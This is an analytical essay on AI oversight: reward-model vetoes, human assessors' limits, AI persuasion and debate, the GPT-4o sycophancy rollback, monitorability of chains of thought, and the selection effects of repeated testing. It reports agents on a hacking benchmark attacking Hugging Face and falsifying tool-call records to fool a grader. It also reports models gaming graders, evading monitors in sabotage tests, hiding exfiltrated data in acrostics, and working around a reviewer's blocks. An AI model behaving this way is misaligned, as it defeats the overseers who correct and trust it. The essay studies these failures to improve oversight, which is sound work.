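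The critics' main objection is to the reading task. The training code cut each passage to fewer than 500 tokens, and the critics estimate that 86–88% of the shortened passages no longer contained enough information to answer the question. A model that answered the other questions perfectly and guessed on these would be right only about 57% of the time. The reward models never saw the passage, so they could reward arguments only for sounding right. When Chandna and colleagues repeated the training, the model chose the same letter for about 98% of questions.

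The critics then supplied the missing text, switched to a newer model and had it reason before answering. With the general reward model, accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original experiment it had stayed near 50%. When they removed the text again but kept the newer model, it learned little, though its accuracy no longer fell as its reward rose. Changing the model and its prompt was therefore enough to stop the decline, which casts doubt on the critics' claim that the missing text entirely explains the reward hacking they reproduced.

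*Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, another version of the critique, includes a reply from Wen's team. The team says that shortening texts is common in training software, and that withholding the passage imitates real supervision because people with limited time can't check long documents. The critics answer that the team's paper never mentions these choices.

Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human study, so its finding that people approved more of the trained models' wrong answers still stands. But the reading experiments mainly show what happens when the source of the reward has no access to the evidence. That is a real risk for a veto, though a developer can avoid the worst of it by giving the reward model the passage.

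The programming result is stronger. The training code also shortened about a third of the programming problems and limited the length of solutions, which may have encouraged dense code, but the critics say they would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the effect. Still, the result comes from only ten evaluators, the rise in their error rates had a p-value of 0.049, and the reward was designed to imitate them. It is moderate evidence that a policy can learn to satisfy the checks people usually make, but weak evidence about how often this happens in well-run training.

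### Agreement between raters

Developers often treat agreement between raters as a sign of quality. In Wen and colleagues' programming task, different evaluators' verdicts correlated with each other at 0.63, but with the truth at only 0.49.

If the evaluators' errors were independent, their verdicts would correlate with each other only because each correlated with the truth, and the correlation would be 0.49 × 0.49, or about 0.24. The actual correlation is much higher, so they tended to make the same mistakes, as one would expect of people who all write two or three simple tests. A majority vote among them would therefore correct few mistakes. It might help more to give them different methods, such as having one read the code while another writes difficult tests.

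Fatigue is a common worry about human assessors, but these experiments provide little evidence on it. Saunders and colleagues' overseers spent hours making decisions in less than a second each. They made labelling mistakes, but the researchers don't say whether these became more frequent over time. In a persuasion study described below, persuaders did not become less effective over many conversations in a row, but persuading people is different from reviewing hundreds of similar answers.

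### When AI systems out-persuade people

A system being trained could also win approval by persuading its assessor. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compares current AI systems with skilled human persuaders. In experiments with 6,923 participants, either a person or an AI system tried to change a participant's mind in a text conversation, usually about a UK policy. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, who had chosen the topics and spent about eight hours preparing.

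On a 100-point scale of agreement, the debaters moved opinions 8.3 points more than a neutral conversation did, and the AI systems moved them 4.6 points more than the debaters did. Debaters who then trained against the AI reduced the gap only slightly. In a separate experiment, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Professional fundraisers increased the average donation by 6.6 pence, and an AI system increased it by 21.3 pence.

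The advantage seems to come from the volume of information. An AI system wrote an average of 294 words per reply almost instantly, while a debater wrote 54 in a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI systems to human length and speed, the systems did no better than the coached debaters. The number of factual claims in a conversation predicted how persuasive it was better than the number of accurate claims did.

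These results don't show that AI systems could mislead trained assessors equally well. The people the systems persuaded were ordinary participants in online surveys, who had no duty to check what they read. They had no correct answer to find, so changing their minds about a policy or giving to charity wasn't a mistake. Hackenburg and colleagues also instructed the systems to persuade and let them reply to objections. But a system in training often submits one piece of work to a rater who has criteria to apply and perhaps a way to test it.

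But the participants' poor judgement of accuracy is relevant to a veto. Their impression that a persuader had lied or made things up had almost no correlation (0.05) with the share of the persuader's claims that were false. An assessor who reads an unfamiliar argument without checking it may do no better.

Persuasion can also affect training without lasting long. When the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI systems' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, but any reward would have been final long before then. Developers could reduce the risk by limiting how much a policy may write in defence of its work, since the AI systems lost their advantage when they had to write as briefly and slowly as people.

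### Time, tools and AI advisers

Human assessors can do much better than Wen and colleagues' evaluators if they have more time. The evaluators had three minutes, but a 5,000-token passage takes about 15 minutes to read. Groups of three to five readers, with no time limit, chose the answers that the study counts as correct, so the evaluators' errors partly measure what careful human judgement can add. This care requires much more labour, because reading a passage in full takes about five times as long as the evaluators had, and using three to five readers multiplies the work again.

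Tools help only if assessors use them well. The programmers could run any test, but the policy had learned to write programs that passed the simple tests people tend to write. A tool that generated difficult tests could have caught many of the incorrect programs, because the dataset's own tests did.

An AI system can also help a person judge another system's answer. In a debate, two AI systems argue for opposing answers and the person decides. Researchers usually compare this with consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for one answer that is often wrong. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) tested both on claims about COVID-19, and *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) used questions about ten scientific and technological discoveries. The table gives human judges' accuracy before and after these exchanges.

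| Questions | With a single adviser | After a debate |
|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 claims | 61.4% → 60.0% | 63.2% → 70.1% |
| Scientific and technological discoveries | 51.3% → 48.8% | 41.3% → 57.6% |

Debate improved human judgement in both studies, but a single adviser did not. The larger gain is less impressive than it looks because the judges in that group started about ten points below those with a single adviser. The second study also reports that the benefit carried over to related topics, but the rise in accuracy there, from 50.6% to 58.4%, was not statistically significant (p = 1.0).

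Even the better result may not be good enough for a veto. Suppose an assessor is right 70% of the time on both exploits and honest answers, so she catches 70% of exploits and wrongly flags 30% of honest answers. In the running example, where an exploit earns 3 and honest work earns 1, no penalty would make honest work more rewarding than both cheating and refusing the task. Her accuracy would have to exceed 75%. Claims about COVID-19 aren't exploits, so this shows only how demanding the requirement is.

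#### Over-reliance on a single adviser

The results for single advisers suggest that AI critics, which evaluate a policy's work for a person, could make that person's judgment worse. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, the accuracy of judges with mainstream views on COVID-19 fell from 63.4% to 55.9% after they heard from one adviser, but rose from 64.2% to 71.1% after a debate. A single adviser also tended to make judges more confident, whether or not they were right.

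Stronger advisers can make human assessors less accurate. *Confirmation bias* (2025), a study of how people oversee AI systems, describes experiments by Khan and colleagues in which judges agreed more often with stronger advisers. The judges became less accurate because those advisers often argued for the wrong answer. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) cites research by Michael and colleagues in which human advisers caused many of the judges' errors by obscuring the relevant evidence.

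These advisers were told to defend an assigned answer, while a developer would ask a critic to be accurate. An honest critic should do less harm, but it could still miss the same exploits as an automated monitor and make the assessor more confident that nothing is wrong. Asking the assessor for a verdict before she sees the critic's opinion would at least show how often that opinion changes her mind, and in which direction.

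Some assessors also use AI systems without permission. Wen and colleagues dismissed programmers whose evaluations seemed to come from ChatGPT, and removed readers who agreed blindly with the model's arguments. Their published error rates therefore come from a screened group. A developer who screens raters less carefully might get worse verdicts, or find that language models produced some of them.

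#### Using assisted judgements as rewards

A debate that helps a person answer a question might not remain helpful once its result becomes a reward, because training would then favour whatever wins debates. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) examines whether debate gives a weaker judge better reward labels for a stronger model's answers than a single adviser or the answer alone. It cites a comparison by Engels and colleagues of four kinds of oversight game. Debate had the highest success rate for a given gap in ability, but success declined in all four as the system under oversight became stronger.

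Mathematical guarantees for assisted judgement also depend on the person. In *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, a person questions an AI system over several rounds, and the guarantees depend on how often a check passes a false claim and how often the person carries out the check incorrectly. If these rates are, for example, 20% and 10%, a false claim survives one round at most 30% of the time and three independent rounds at most 2.7% of the time. If the policy has learned which check the person always gets wrong, the rounds are no longer independent, and repeating that check adds no protection.

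## Vetoes and outside assessors at AI companies

Human assessors sometimes sense that something is wrong but cannot say what. In April 2025, some of OpenAI's expert testers had this reaction to an update of GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT. OpenAI released the update anyway and began withdrawing it four days later.

### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI's updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) attributes this to several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own. One added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

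A signal that only adds to the total is weaker than a veto, because another signal can outweigh it. Suppose the primary reward is 0.8 for a candid answer and 0.6 for a flattering one, while users rate them 0.5 and 0.9. If the trainer multiplies the user rating by a weight w and adds it to the primary reward, the flattering answer earns more when

0.6 + 0.9w > 0.8 + 0.5w

which means when w exceeds 0.5. At a weight of 0.4 training favours candour, and at 0.6 it favours flattery, so a modest change in weights can reverse what the policy learns. An assessor who zeroed the whole reward of every flattering answer would have prevented this at any weight, as long as she recognised the flattery.

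OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment and doesn't separate the effect of the thumbs data from the effects of the other changes. Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher whose reaction appears in *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, thinks any use of thumbs-up data is risky because he doesn't think anyone understands all the ways it can go wrong. Meta's experience with heart reactions also suggests that this kind of data is risky.

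OpenAI had several chances to catch the problem before release. Its automated behaviour tests generally looked good, but none of those that counted towards the release tracked sycophancy. In a live trial, the small group of users who received the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers reported that the model "felt" slightly off, though they were more concerned about its tone and style than about sycophancy. OpenAI had to decide whether these impressions alone justified holding back the update, and it released the update based on the users' positive response.

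The trial was a poor check on the new reward because both relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback, and a model trained to earn thumbs-up should do well in a trial that counts them. The testers were the only assessors who both disliked the result and had no part in the reward, but they could not block the release. OpenAI's safety tests could, but they mostly covered harm by malicious users.

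OpenAI later called the decision wrong. It promised to treat deception, hallucination, unreliability and personality problems as reasons to block a release, even if the only evidence is qualitative and the trial results look good. It also added tests for sycophancy and planned to let volunteers test models early. These changes give the testers' unease more weight, although OpenAI still decides how much unease is enough to block a release. A late veto also harms users. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time.

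### A check that did not exist

A trained system can respond to an assessor it has only imagined. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on a hacking benchmark attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, examined what the agents had been trying to do.

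In the ExploitGym benchmark, an agent must break into a program through a specified weakness and retrieve a piece of data called a flag. Some of the tasks were impossible by mistake. Agents given these tasks found a way to exchange messages and within hours worked out how to generate the correct flag for any task. Submitting it would have earned them a pass, but they had concluded from a paper about the benchmark that the scorer would read their transcripts and disqualify anyone who had obtained the flag in an unintended way. As METR understands it, OpenAI never implemented this check.

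The agents therefore put most of their joint effort into fooling the scorer. They tried to replace the target programs with easier ones, set up tripwires that would send back information about the scorer after an agent had submitted its work, and looked for ways to edit their own records. METR judged that the attack on Hugging Face grew out of these efforts and was mainly meant to learn how the scorer worked, and secondarily to steal answers.

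The expected veto prevented one kind of cheating, since the agents held back flags that would have passed. It also gave them a reason to tamper with evidence. METR found falsified tool calls in at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts, where the recorded command differed from the one the agent had run. All the cases it found were small tests, though larger falsifications would have been harder to detect.

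ExploitGym was an evaluation, so this happened without training on its results. A policy that already pursues scores can look for a test's weaknesses while taking it, even if the result never enters the reward. METR did not investigate how the agents acquired this tendency, because OpenAI's terms excluded that question.

### How often models reason about being assessed

In less dramatic cases, a model mentions the grader in its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) give a simple example in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, a summary of their experiments on o3. They asked a version from late in training for a random odd number and included what looked like stray data about a grader that rewarded even numbers, and the model answered 4.

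OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report on a model released that September, uses "metagaming" for reasoning about how the model will be graded, rewarded or monitored. It reserves "oversight gaming" for cases where the model acts on this reasoning in a way that undermines the meaning of the test result.

The table gives rates for several recent models. Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, measured the rates for its own scenarios. OpenAI measured the rates for coding tasks by giving its models real tasks from its employees, with another model simulating the tools.

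| Setting | Model | Share showing awareness |
|---|---|---|
| Sample of training episodes, awareness of a grader | Claude Opus 4.8 | about 5% |
| Apollo's scenarios, very high reasoning effort | GPT-5.5 | 27.7% |
| Apollo's scenarios, very high reasoning effort | GPT-6 Astra | 41.1% |
| Apollo's scenarios, maximum reasoning effort | GPT-6 Astra | 50.6% |
| Simulated coding tasks | GPT-5.6 Sol | 2.8% |
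| Simulated coding tasks | GPT-6 Astra | 9.6% |
| The original coding traffic | Several models | 0.76% |

Højmark and colleagues report the first figure, which Anthropic obtained by reading the model's internal activations. The other figures count only awareness that a model expressed in its reasoning. Rates from different settings aren't comparable, because an artificial scenario is easier to recognise than a copy of an ordinary working day. But within each setting, the newer model showed more awareness.

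Anthropic's models show a similar trend. Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5 expressed awareness of being tested significantly more often than earlier models, and that its internal representations could largely distinguish tests from real use. Anthropic has so far found only modest effects on behaviour. The evidence for Opus 4.8 is mixed. *Claude Opus 4.8*, a commentary on that model's safety report, notes that the model expressed awareness more often than other recent models, but that data from Petri, an automated testing tool, suggested the opposite. Anthropic seemed confident that the Petri result was wrong.

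All of these measurements could be too low. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* objects that monitoring a chain of thought misses reasoning the model never writes down. It adds that the evaluators came largely from the same family as the model they assessed, so their agreement may reflect shared assumptions. Wong and colleagues' experiments suggest that even judges from different developers can share blind spots.

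#### Whether awareness distorts the results

Across the 54,218 coding tasks, OpenAI's monitor flagged serious misconduct by Astra in 34, which is 53% fewer than the 73 for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. When OpenAI excluded every task in which either model had expressed awareness of being tested, the difference was about 57%. Expressed awareness therefore doesn't explain Astra's better result, although awareness that wasn't expressed still could.

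Apollo was more cautious about its own tests, and considers Astra's low rates of misconduct weak evidence about its alignment because the model so often recognised the tests and Apollo had little time. In one scenario, for example, Astra falsified data in 0.17% of runs (17 of 10,000), compared with 36% (36 of 100) for GPT-5.6 Sol.

Awareness of being tested can also make a model look worse than it is. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, gave Astra simulated hacking challenges in which someone appeared to have left internet access on by accident. Astra took malicious actions against outside targets in 60 of 499 runs. When the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly, it did so in 2 of 500 runs. Astra often considered whether the environment was simulated. If it attacks only targets it correctly judges to be fake, these results overstate the danger. But AISI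 notes that in earlier incidents, other developers' models had wrongly described parts of a real environment as simulated before they acted. A model that attacks only targets it believes are fake could therefore still attack real ones.

### Keeping graders away from the reasoning

Developers know about most of this awareness only because models write it down in their chain of thought. The experiments on penalised reasoning suggest that penalising these statements can teach a model to stop writing them, so some developers try to hide the chain of thought from whatever supplies the reward. According to METR, OpenAI tries to avoid training on chains of thought. METR suggests this may be why the agents in the Hugging Face incident tampered with the record of their actions but did not alter their written reasoning. A scorer could also have read the reasoning, but the agents may have learned that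 graders don't look at it.

Such a rule is easy to break by accident. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes a technical error that exposed about 8% of chains of thought to the reward function. The error affected Claude Mythos, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, and went unnoticed for a long time. An earlier error had exposed fewer episodes, near the end of Opus 4.6's training. Redwood argues that Anthropic should have reworked its development process after finding the earlier error.

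An error can matter even if it affects only 8% of episodes. If it occurred at random and the model couldn't tell which episodes were affected, it would have put pressure on all of the model's reasoning, at about a twelfth of full strength. The effect would then depend on what the reward function penalised and how often.

#### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's experience with Astra suggests that hiding a model's reasoning from graders may not be enough to keep it monitorable. Earlier in 2026, OpenAI described its models' reasoning as generally easy to monitor. By September it was reporting a substantial decline in monitorability for Astra, although it was fairly confident that grading had put no significant direct pressure on the chain of thought.

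Part of the decline arose without any attempt at concealment, because Astra wrote less before answering, sometimes almost nothing, which left a monitor with less evidence. When it wrote more, the difference from GPT-5.6 Sol mostly disappeared, but it persisted in some tests. For example, a patient's opinion could shift Astra's answers to health questions while its reasoning gave what looked like an independent justification. However, Astra's final answers acknowledged such influences more often than GPT-5.6 Sol's did.

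Astra also had much more control over what it wrote in its chain of thought than GPT-5.5 Thinking or GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI gave the models instructions about their reasoning, such as avoiding certain words or using only lowercase letters, and compared chains of thought of similar length. GPT-5.5 Thinking complied in 1.7% of cases, GPT-5.6 Sol in 16.1% and Astra in 60.9%. When a user asked Astra a trivia question and told it to think about anything else, its chain of thought described sunlight on a wooden desk, and it then gave the correct answer.

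A model with this ability could hide a plan if it had one. To test this, OpenAI told Astra to sabotage a reconstructed copy of its internal systems while doing ordinary programming work, and to conceal the sabotage from monitors. Astra was substantially better than GPT-5.6 Sol at evading monitors that read only the reasoning. A sensitive monitor that read both the reasoning and the actions almost always caught it. The monitoring system OpenAI has in operation was less reliable, and Astra sometimes avoided triggering the top-priority alert that summons the security team.

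A monitor that reads only actions did better on Astra than on GPT-5.6 Sol, but partly by luck. In one test, both models smuggled out the same confidential figures. GPT-5.6 Sol hid them in acrostics and image data, while Astra usually put them in conspicuous coded comments. OpenAI concludes that Astra was worse at hiding the violation but no less intent on hiding it.

Most of the evidence of evasion comes from tests that told the model to evade. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) contrasts this evidence with results in which Astra broke safety restrictions less often than its predecessor. OpenAI also found no sign that Astra could hide complex reasoning inside unrelated text, so the risk may be largely limited to misconduct that takes little written reasoning. But Astra can do much more without writing its reasoning down than earlier models could, and in some cases merely knowing about a monitor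 led it to attempt evasion.

OpenAI doesn't know why control over the chain of thought increased. It rose during reinforcement learning, along with the ability to solve problems without written reasoning. Possibly, a model that no longer needs to write out its reasoning can write something else. OpenAI is quite confident that Astra's architecture did not cause the increase. Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new, more efficient AI architecture* (2026) describes experts' alarm about that architecture, the looped Transformer, but they mainly feared the precedent it would set. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, warned that other companies might go further even if OpenAI does not, and called for an industry standard.

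These findings support using veto assessors that see a model's actions as well as its reasoning. They also weaken the case for holding an unmonitored chain of thought in reserve as reliable evidence. OpenAI expects that a few more declines of this size would make it much less able to detect many kinds of misconduct. It has promised not to accept further decline beyond a limit unless it finds new ways to show that a model's good behaviour generalises.

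### Who can stop what

Some assessors at OpenAI can stop a model while it works. Auto-review, a feature of the company's coding tool Codex, has a second model judge certain commands before they run. If the second model blocks a command, the first receives an instruction not to attempt anything substantially similar.

OpenAI tested how models respond to a reviewer's refusal. At maximum reasoning effort, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get around the refusal in 5% of runs, mostly by retrying similar commands. In 0.3% of cases it exploited gaps in OpenAI's setup of the reviewer. Astra made no such attempts. When the obstacle was an ordinary barrier such as an access error, Astra tried to get around it in 19% of runs, compared with 64% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra had apparently learned to respect an explicit veto better than an implied one.

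OpenAI also monitors all of Astra's internal work with tools, and the monitor alerts staff who can halt it. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*, a process stops if staff cannot confirm within 30 minutes that an alert is false. The default was the opposite for the GPT-4o release, which went ahead despite testers' unexplained doubts.

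The assessors from outside the company had less power.

| Assessor | What it could see | Independence | Power to stop something |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o's expert testers | The finished model, in conversation | OpenAI staff | None in April 2025 |
| OpenAI's internal monitor | All tool use, including reasoning | OpenAI built and runs it | Staff can halt the work |
| Apollo | A near-final Astra for three days, with its reasoning for two | Outside organisation | OpenAI made the release decision |
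| AISI | Astra's actions and reasoning in simulations | Government body | OpenAI made the release decision |
| METR | About 1,300 transcripts, over six days on site | Unpaid, but OpenAI set the scope and could redact | None, since the attack was over |

Limited access affected what these assessors could conclude. Apollo had to compare Astra's awareness with that of GPT-5.5 because it had no access to GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning. METR could not run the main model involved in the incident. OpenAI originally planned two days for the investigation. It then invited the researchers back twice and gave them more data, which led them to expand and revise their findings considerably.

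METR depends on good relations with AI companies, and it acknowledges that fear of discouraging future invitations influenced some of its decisions about drafting and redaction. It stands by its conclusions and says OpenAI removed nothing important to them beyond what the text discloses. On LessWrong, where *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning* also appeared, a commenter blamed OpenAI for the restrictive terms. The commenter wanted companies to grant the access and editorial freedom that the US National Transportation Safety Board has when it investigates accidents, and to be required to do so by law if necessary.

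The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants investigators to ask whether particular training runs reinforced the misconduct, and whether the developer's remedies would address the cause. The investigation into the incident had to leave these questions out, though they are the most useful ones for anyone designing a veto. Answering them would take deep access and perhaps weeks or months, but it could identify the reward that went wrong, whereas a study of transcripts mostly describes the resulting misconduct.

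### When repeated testing becomes selection

An outside assessor's findings don't enter the reward automatically. Apollo tested a near-final model, and METR's report came out after the incident, so neither could have shaped most of the training that led to the behaviour they studied. Developers can still use the findings to change how they train the next version.

*Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) describes how OpenAI paused access to a model trained for long tasks after it failed, during limited internal use, in ways that existing tests had not caught. OpenAI built new tests from the failures, improved the model's alignment and added monitoring of whole tasks before restoring limited access.

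Few people would want a developer to do anything else. But if a developer revises a model until it passes, the test begins to select which model survives. Suppose each revision removes a flaw with probability r. The test always passes a sound version, and it misses the flaw in an unsound version with probability m. The chance that a version which passes still has the flaw is then

(1 − r)m / [ (1 − r)m + r ]

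Suppose m, the chance that a flawed version passes, is 10%. If half of all revisions work, about 9% of passing versions are flawed. If only one revision in ten works, 47% are. If no revision works, every passing version is flawed, and a developer who keeps trying will still get a pass eventually. The chance of at least one pass in ten attempts is 65%.

The developer sees the same passing result in each case. The result is more reassuring if the revisions addressed the cause of the earlier failures, but the developer can't tell from the test whether they did. A report that a model passed is therefore easier to interpret if it also includes how many versions failed and what the developer changed between them.

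The calculation assumes that the test misses flaws at random. If developers train each revision on cases that resemble the test, the model may learn to behave well only in those cases, and m rises with every round. Release tests are rarer than rewards, but a single failed test can carry much more information, because developers read the transcripts, work out what went wrong and design a remedy.

OpenAI took some precautions with Astra. It built the tests of Auto-review and of ordinary barriers after training had finished. An attacking model that had supplied no training data wrote half of the prompts for OpenAI's fixed tests of resistance to misuse. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI planted a tempting but forbidden target among very difficult hacking tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol mounted a substantial attack on the target in 55.4% of runs at maximum effort, while Astra did so in none. OpenAI says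 it did not build training tasks to match this test, although it does penalise cheating in other tasks.

These tests are fairer than ones the model has trained on, but Astra's reasoning still often considered whether the hacking tasks were impossible by design. When a model reasons about its graders during a test, OpenAI suggests treating that test much like one the model saw in training.

An outside assessor could help by keeping a second test in reserve. If that test also misses 10% of flawed versions, independently of the first, the 47% in the example falls to about 8%. To preserve the test, the assessor would have to tell the developer little beyond whether the model passed. If it explained what went wrong so that the developer could fix the flaw, it would need a new test for the revised model.
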